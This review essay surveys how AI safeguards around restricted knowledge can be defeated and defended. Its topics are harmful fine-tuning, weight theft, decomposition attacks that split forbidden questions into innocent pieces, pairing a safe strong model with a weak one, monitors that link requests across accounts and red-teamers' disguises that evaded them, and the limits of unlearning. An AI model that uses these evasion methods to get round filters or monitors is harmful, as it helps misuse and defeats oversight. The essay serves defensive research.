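*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds that attackers can write training data that teaches harmful behavior without setting off a service's filters. The study tested how well 21 open models kept refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted only attacks that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the worst attack. Size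 didn't help. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93 after training on a set of only 64 harmful examples.

Customers can also weaken a boundary by accident. In the same tests, training on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

Unlike the owner of a published model, a service can limit how long customers train and how much suspicious data gets through. Hossain and colleagues imitated such limits with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. Under those conditions, a defense called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced another's only to 0.41. Booster made almost no difference against full-strength fine-tuning.

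The service can also test each customized model before anyone uses it, and keep filtering its answers. A simpler precaution is to offer fine-tuning only on a version that lacks the restricted material, such as one trained on filtered data or one with the restricted modules removed. Customers could then retrain it as much as they liked without recovering that material.

If someone steals the weights, none of the operator's limits apply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also found that OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model released with results from deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Developers of the others gave users little evidence of how well their safeguards would withstand such fine-tuning.

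Theft is a more realistic risk for a hospital's fine-tuned model than for a leading AI company's largest model. The hospital's model might fit on one portable drive, and system administrators, backup services and outside contractors may all be able to copy it. The hospital can't recall a copied model the way it can close a stolen account or replace a leaked key. If it trains a model on patient records, it has to guard every copy of the weights as carefully as the records, even if the model has learned to refuse to reveal patient information.

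## Whether protected knowledge can be separated from permitted knowledge

Suppose a firm lets its staff ask an AI model for average salaries but not for any individual's salary. A clerk learns that five people in an office earn 60,000 on average, and that four of them earn 55,000 on average. The five together earn 300,000 and the four earn 220,000, so the clerk can work out that the fifth earns 80,000, although neither answer broke a rule. Database researchers call this the inference problem. It can arise even if the model never saw a salary in training, so that none could be recovered from its weights.

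Noninterference would prevent this leak, but a strict system couldn't give the clerk the average for five people at all, because that average depends on the fifth person's salary. Noninterference also doesn't help when a user can infer the secret from the permitted records alone. A clerk who schedules six visits to a cancer specialist can guess the diagnosis, even if the assistant has never read the pathology report.

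A database can add random errors to its answers. If each average may be off by up to 1,000, the clerk can only place the fifth salary between 71,000 and 89,000. But honest users also get less accurate averages, and someone who can repeat the question may be able to cancel out the errors. The database could instead record each user's questions and block any whose answer would reveal a secret when combined with earlier ones, but two clerks could get around this by pooling their answers. Checking every combination in advance soon becomes impractical, since even 20 permitted answers form more than a million combinations.

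### Limits on judging answers by their meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters for language models face a harder version of this problem. They derived two limits for filters that enforce rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes.

The first limit applies to programs that models write. Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behavior is permitted. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A filter could also reject every program it can't verify, but it would then reject many harmless ones.

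The second limit holds for texts of bounded length. Suppose a user and a model share a private code, and the model writes its reply in that code. Glukhov and colleagues reason that an encoded version of a forbidden text should also be forbidden if the user can decode it. But for any harmless sentence, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that sentence. A filter that checks only the reply, without access to the user's code, therefore has to permit everything or forbid everything.

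The proof assumes the model can apply any such code without mistakes, which models in 2023 often couldn't do unless they had a tool for running programs. It also doesn't cover filters that read the request together with the reply, or filters that read the model's activations. Anthropic's second generation of filters does both. The proof doesn't estimate how often a real filter fails, and it gives an attacker no way to extract a secret the model never learned.

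Glukhov and colleagues' other argument is more worrying in practice, because it applies even to a filter that judges every reply correctly. A user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterward. Ransomware, for instance, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses. The attacker, however, needs to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. A model that only prints single letters reveals nothing, because anyone who can arrange the letters into a secret already knows it. The risk is greatest when the pieces are hard to produce and the plan for combining them is easy to find. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use access controls and monitoring, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it.

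### Measuring leakage through safe answers

A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker can learn this way. A small model split a forbidden question into innocent ones, put them to a larger model and combined the replies. If p₀ is the probability that the small model gave the correct answer beforehand and p₁ is the probability afterward, then

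leakage = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀).

A rise from 25 to 90 percent gives a leakage of 1.15, using natural logarithms. The factor p₁ keeps the measure from exaggerating trivial gains. A rise from 10 to 90 percent and one from 0.1 to 0.9 percent are both ninefold, but the first gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second 0.02.

The test used biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that a safety filter had marked as unsafe. On biology, splitting the questions leaked 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a standard jailbreak. Splitting also set off fewer filter alarms (0.34 per attack with the first model, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak). On chemistry, splitting clearly beat the jailbreak with only one of the two models. The filter had only 8 billion parameters, so a better one might have caught more.

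Glukhov and colleagues also designed a defense that guarantees a limit on leakage by sometimes returning nothing. If the most revealing answer could leak L and the limit is ε, the system answers with probability

t = ε / L.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, it answers one question in ten, so honest users lose 90 percent of the benefit. To keep the total for ten independent answers below 0.1, it could answer only one question in a hundred, and few people would use such a system. More generally, they prove that any defense with a leakage limit also restricts what honest users can learn, unless those users and the attacker want different information, and a vaccine researcher often wants the same information as an attacker.

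### Combining two models

An attacker can also divide the work between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that doesn't. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this on 300 tasks that required working code with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part and the weak model did the easy, harmful part. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. Splitting the tasks but using only one model helped very little.

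The gain was smaller for Mixtral, another weak model, which succeeded in 25 percent of tasks alone and 31 percent with Claude's help. Claude wrote the test questions and GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors could not easily explain a jump from 3 to 43 percent. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the strength of either model, so a developer's safety tests can go out of date when someone else releases a better open model.

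Newer models remain vulnerable. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) generated 4,800 candidate questions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. They tested attacks on the 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused and strong models that didn't refuse could answer. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1 percent of the time when asked directly, 19 percent with the best ordinary jailbreak and 51 percent when the questions were split. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers were lucky guesses. For models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting.

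These attacks affect every proposal for a need-to-know boundary. To stop them, role training and filters have to recognize a harmless-looking piece as part of something forbidden. Retrieval with perfect permission checks will still deliver permitted documents that imply a restricted fact. A model trained on filtered data can't supply the missing pieces, but it could still help a user assemble facts collected elsewhere.

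### Monitoring conversations and accounts

The obvious response is to judge requests together, which monitors already do well within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users, AI agents and tools. For harmful tasks split into innocent steps, monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95, meaning a 95% chance of rating a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

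But all the monitors were poor at raising the first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. A late alarm may still help a company close an account, but it can't undo a disclosure, such as a clerk learning a patient's diagnosis.

Spreading the steps over several conversations makes detection harder. In a 2025 test by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, a filter trained on examples of these attacks had an AUC of only 0.76 when it classified split-up questions one at a time. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a larger model review them together, which raised that model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless requests, and the method works only if the developer can trace all the requests to one user.

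Some attackers use many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a real campaign against thirty targets in which attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code. Anthropic later identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

They built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. It scores how suspicious each request is, groups it with similar requests from other accounts, and calls a language model to review a group when enough evidence accumulates. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic. The table shows how it performed with different amounts of harmless traffic. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

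| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. But at the lower rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would still wrongly refuse about 15,000 of them, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. Even when the monitor catches a campaign, the attacker may have obtained several pieces of information before the first block. Six testers spent two months attacking the monitor and found ways to disguise related requests so that the monitor put them in different groups. Brown and colleagues improved the grouping,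 but say the monitor doesn't solve the problem.

*TwinGate* (2026) reports that its system, designed for traffic that the service can't trace to users, substantially outperforms earlier defenses. However, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service can't tell from its traffic alone whether unlinked accounts pool their answers. To tell, it would need extra evidence such as reliable identity checks, a cost for creating accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

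A hospital can track what each user learns more easily than the operator of a public chatbot can, because it knows its employees and can give each of them one account. It can review what a clerk has learned from the model over a month, but it can't see what two clerks tell each other in person. For public models, identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. Wybitul's default refusal of ambiguous requests would also keep unverified attackers from getting many of the pieces they need to reconstruct protected knowledge.

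### Entangled knowledge

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would avoid some of this monitoring, but honest users may need the same knowledge. Vaccine developers and people who want to make a pathogen more dangerous both need to know how a virus enters cells and how the immune system recognizes it. Researchers call knowledge entangled when a model stores or processes two subjects in overlapping ways, so that removing one damages the other.

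Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran a controlled test of that effect. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on the same Wikipedia text, about 3.7 percent of which was biology. They used gradient routing, as GRAM does, to direct biology into a small set of weights. The share of training that used routing ranged from none for one model to all for another, and models with more routing kept biology more separate from other subjects.

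The researchers then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from each model. For the same amount of biology forgotten, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model with two of the methods, including RMU, and about three quarters as much with the third. That last difference is small enough to be uncertain. The models lost more knowledge of nearby subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than of distant ones. The models were small, and the special training may have changed more than entanglement, but the experiment rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method as explanations for the results.

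Better training can therefore reduce entanglement, but it can't remove the overlap between the subjects themselves. Even if a developer separates the weights cleanly, a vaccine researcher without access to the viral biology module loses knowledge that is relevant to vaccines.

Crude removal also harms answers to questions that merely mention a forbidden subject. *BLUR* (2025) gives an example that combines a question about norovirus with one about Euler's theorem in number theory. After unlearning, the model still gave a mostly usable answer when asked about the theorem alone, but its answer to the combined question contained nothing useful about the theorem.

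Data filtering also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a filter that caught 98 percent of unwanted documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were unwanted. It removed more than 8 percent of the training data. If the 44 percent rate held across all the removed data, the filter removed harmless text amounting to about 4.5 percent of the training data.

### Facts that imply other facts

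A developer who removes one fact from a model may leave others that imply it. Suppose the developer removes a patient's tuberculosis diagnosis, but leaves the facts that she takes a certain drug and that doctors prescribe it only for tuberculosis. The model can still infer the diagnosis in one step.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a stricter definition of forgetting. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed and R a set of logical rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k only if

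k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where Ω contains everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. In the example, the developer has to remove either the patient's prescription or the drug's use. Removing the prescription affects one record, while removing the drug's use would make the model worse for every doctor and pharmacist. The choice of which supporting fact to remove therefore matters a great deal.

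*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes searching backward from a forbidden fact for the facts that support it, then cutting selected links. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses six kinds of logical inference to test whether a model can still deduce a removed fact in several steps. Both approaches suit facts with clear logical links better than they suit virology, where nobody can list every fact that might help someone reach a dangerous conclusion.

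Connections between facts also affect what survives unlearning, but the effect depends on the method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that models recalled well-connected facts more easily before unlearning. Those facts were still somewhat more likely to survive a method that mostly overrides the model's answers, but in all eight combinations of subject and model, they were less likely to survive one that trains directly against the unwanted text. The correlations were modest, averaging between 0.14 and 0.33 in absolute value, so a developer couldn't use them to predict whether a particular secret would leak.

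### Rederiving knowledge by reasoning

A strong model might also rediscover dangerous knowledge that a developer filtered out, by reasoning from the science that remains. No published experiment appears to test this directly. The closest work is *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), which proposes a way to measure scientific discovery. Researchers would remove a known result from a model, along with its paraphrases, the intermediate steps that imply it and any chain of reasoning that leads to it, then test whether the model could derive the result again from what was left.

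The indirect evidence differs by subject. In cybersecurity, models such as Mythos Preview have found large numbers of previously unknown flaws by examining code. Removing all descriptions of known flaws from the training data would therefore not stop a sufficiently capable model from rediscovering some of them. The model would need general skill in programming and security to do this, but that skill is much harder to remove without making the model less useful to ordinary programmers.

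Biology probably gives more protection, because many of its facts come from experiments and can't be worked out by reasoning alone. Roland and colleagues also found that filtering remained effective as their models grew, but they didn't test whether a model could infer the missing knowledge. Some confidential facts, such as an informant's name, may be impossible to infer, but a diagnosis may be easy to infer from a prescription.

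A direct test would compare two strong models that differ only in whether their training data included a chosen body of knowledge. Both would reason at length about questions that require that knowledge. Researchers would have to search the filtered data for missed documents, because a model could appear to have derived an answer that it had memorized from a stray paragraph. The test could use harmless results from chemistry or medicine in place of dangerous ones.

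### Cost, delay and cleaner divisions

Supporters of these boundaries can reply that few security measures make an attack impossible. A boundary can still be useful if it makes an attack slower, more expensive or easier to notice. If the terms of a merger have to stay secret for only two weeks, delaying an attacker by a month protects them as well as a perfect defense would. The same delay would do little to protect an informant's name, which may have to stay secret for decades.

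Some evidence suggests that developers can make protected knowledge considerably harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined data filtering with training that suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the medical performance of an unfiltered one as they did after filtering alone. The suppression also removed some permitted knowledge, though the trade-off improved with model size.

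Whether a 20-fold increase matters depends on the starting price. If retraining a filtered model costs $50 in computing, as in the attack that Maiwald and colleagues priced, 20 times as much is only $1,000. Finding 20 times as much good training text could be a bigger obstacle, especially in a specialized field. The result also comes from retraining, so it is little evidence about attackers who combine safe answers from a model they can't modify.

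Another reply is that some subjects divide more cleanly than others. Wybitul points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists controlled chemicals and their precursors. A developer could use such lists to restrict particular components without restricting all of chemistry. Wybitul accepts that other harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

Roland and colleagues' removable modules support this reply for whole fields, because a developer can remove the virology module for a user who only wants help with nuclear physics. But that module was trained on virology papers in general, and it doesn't separate knowledge for making vaccines from knowledge for making pathogens more dangerous. A vaccine researcher would get the whole module, so the developer would have to rely on vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse.
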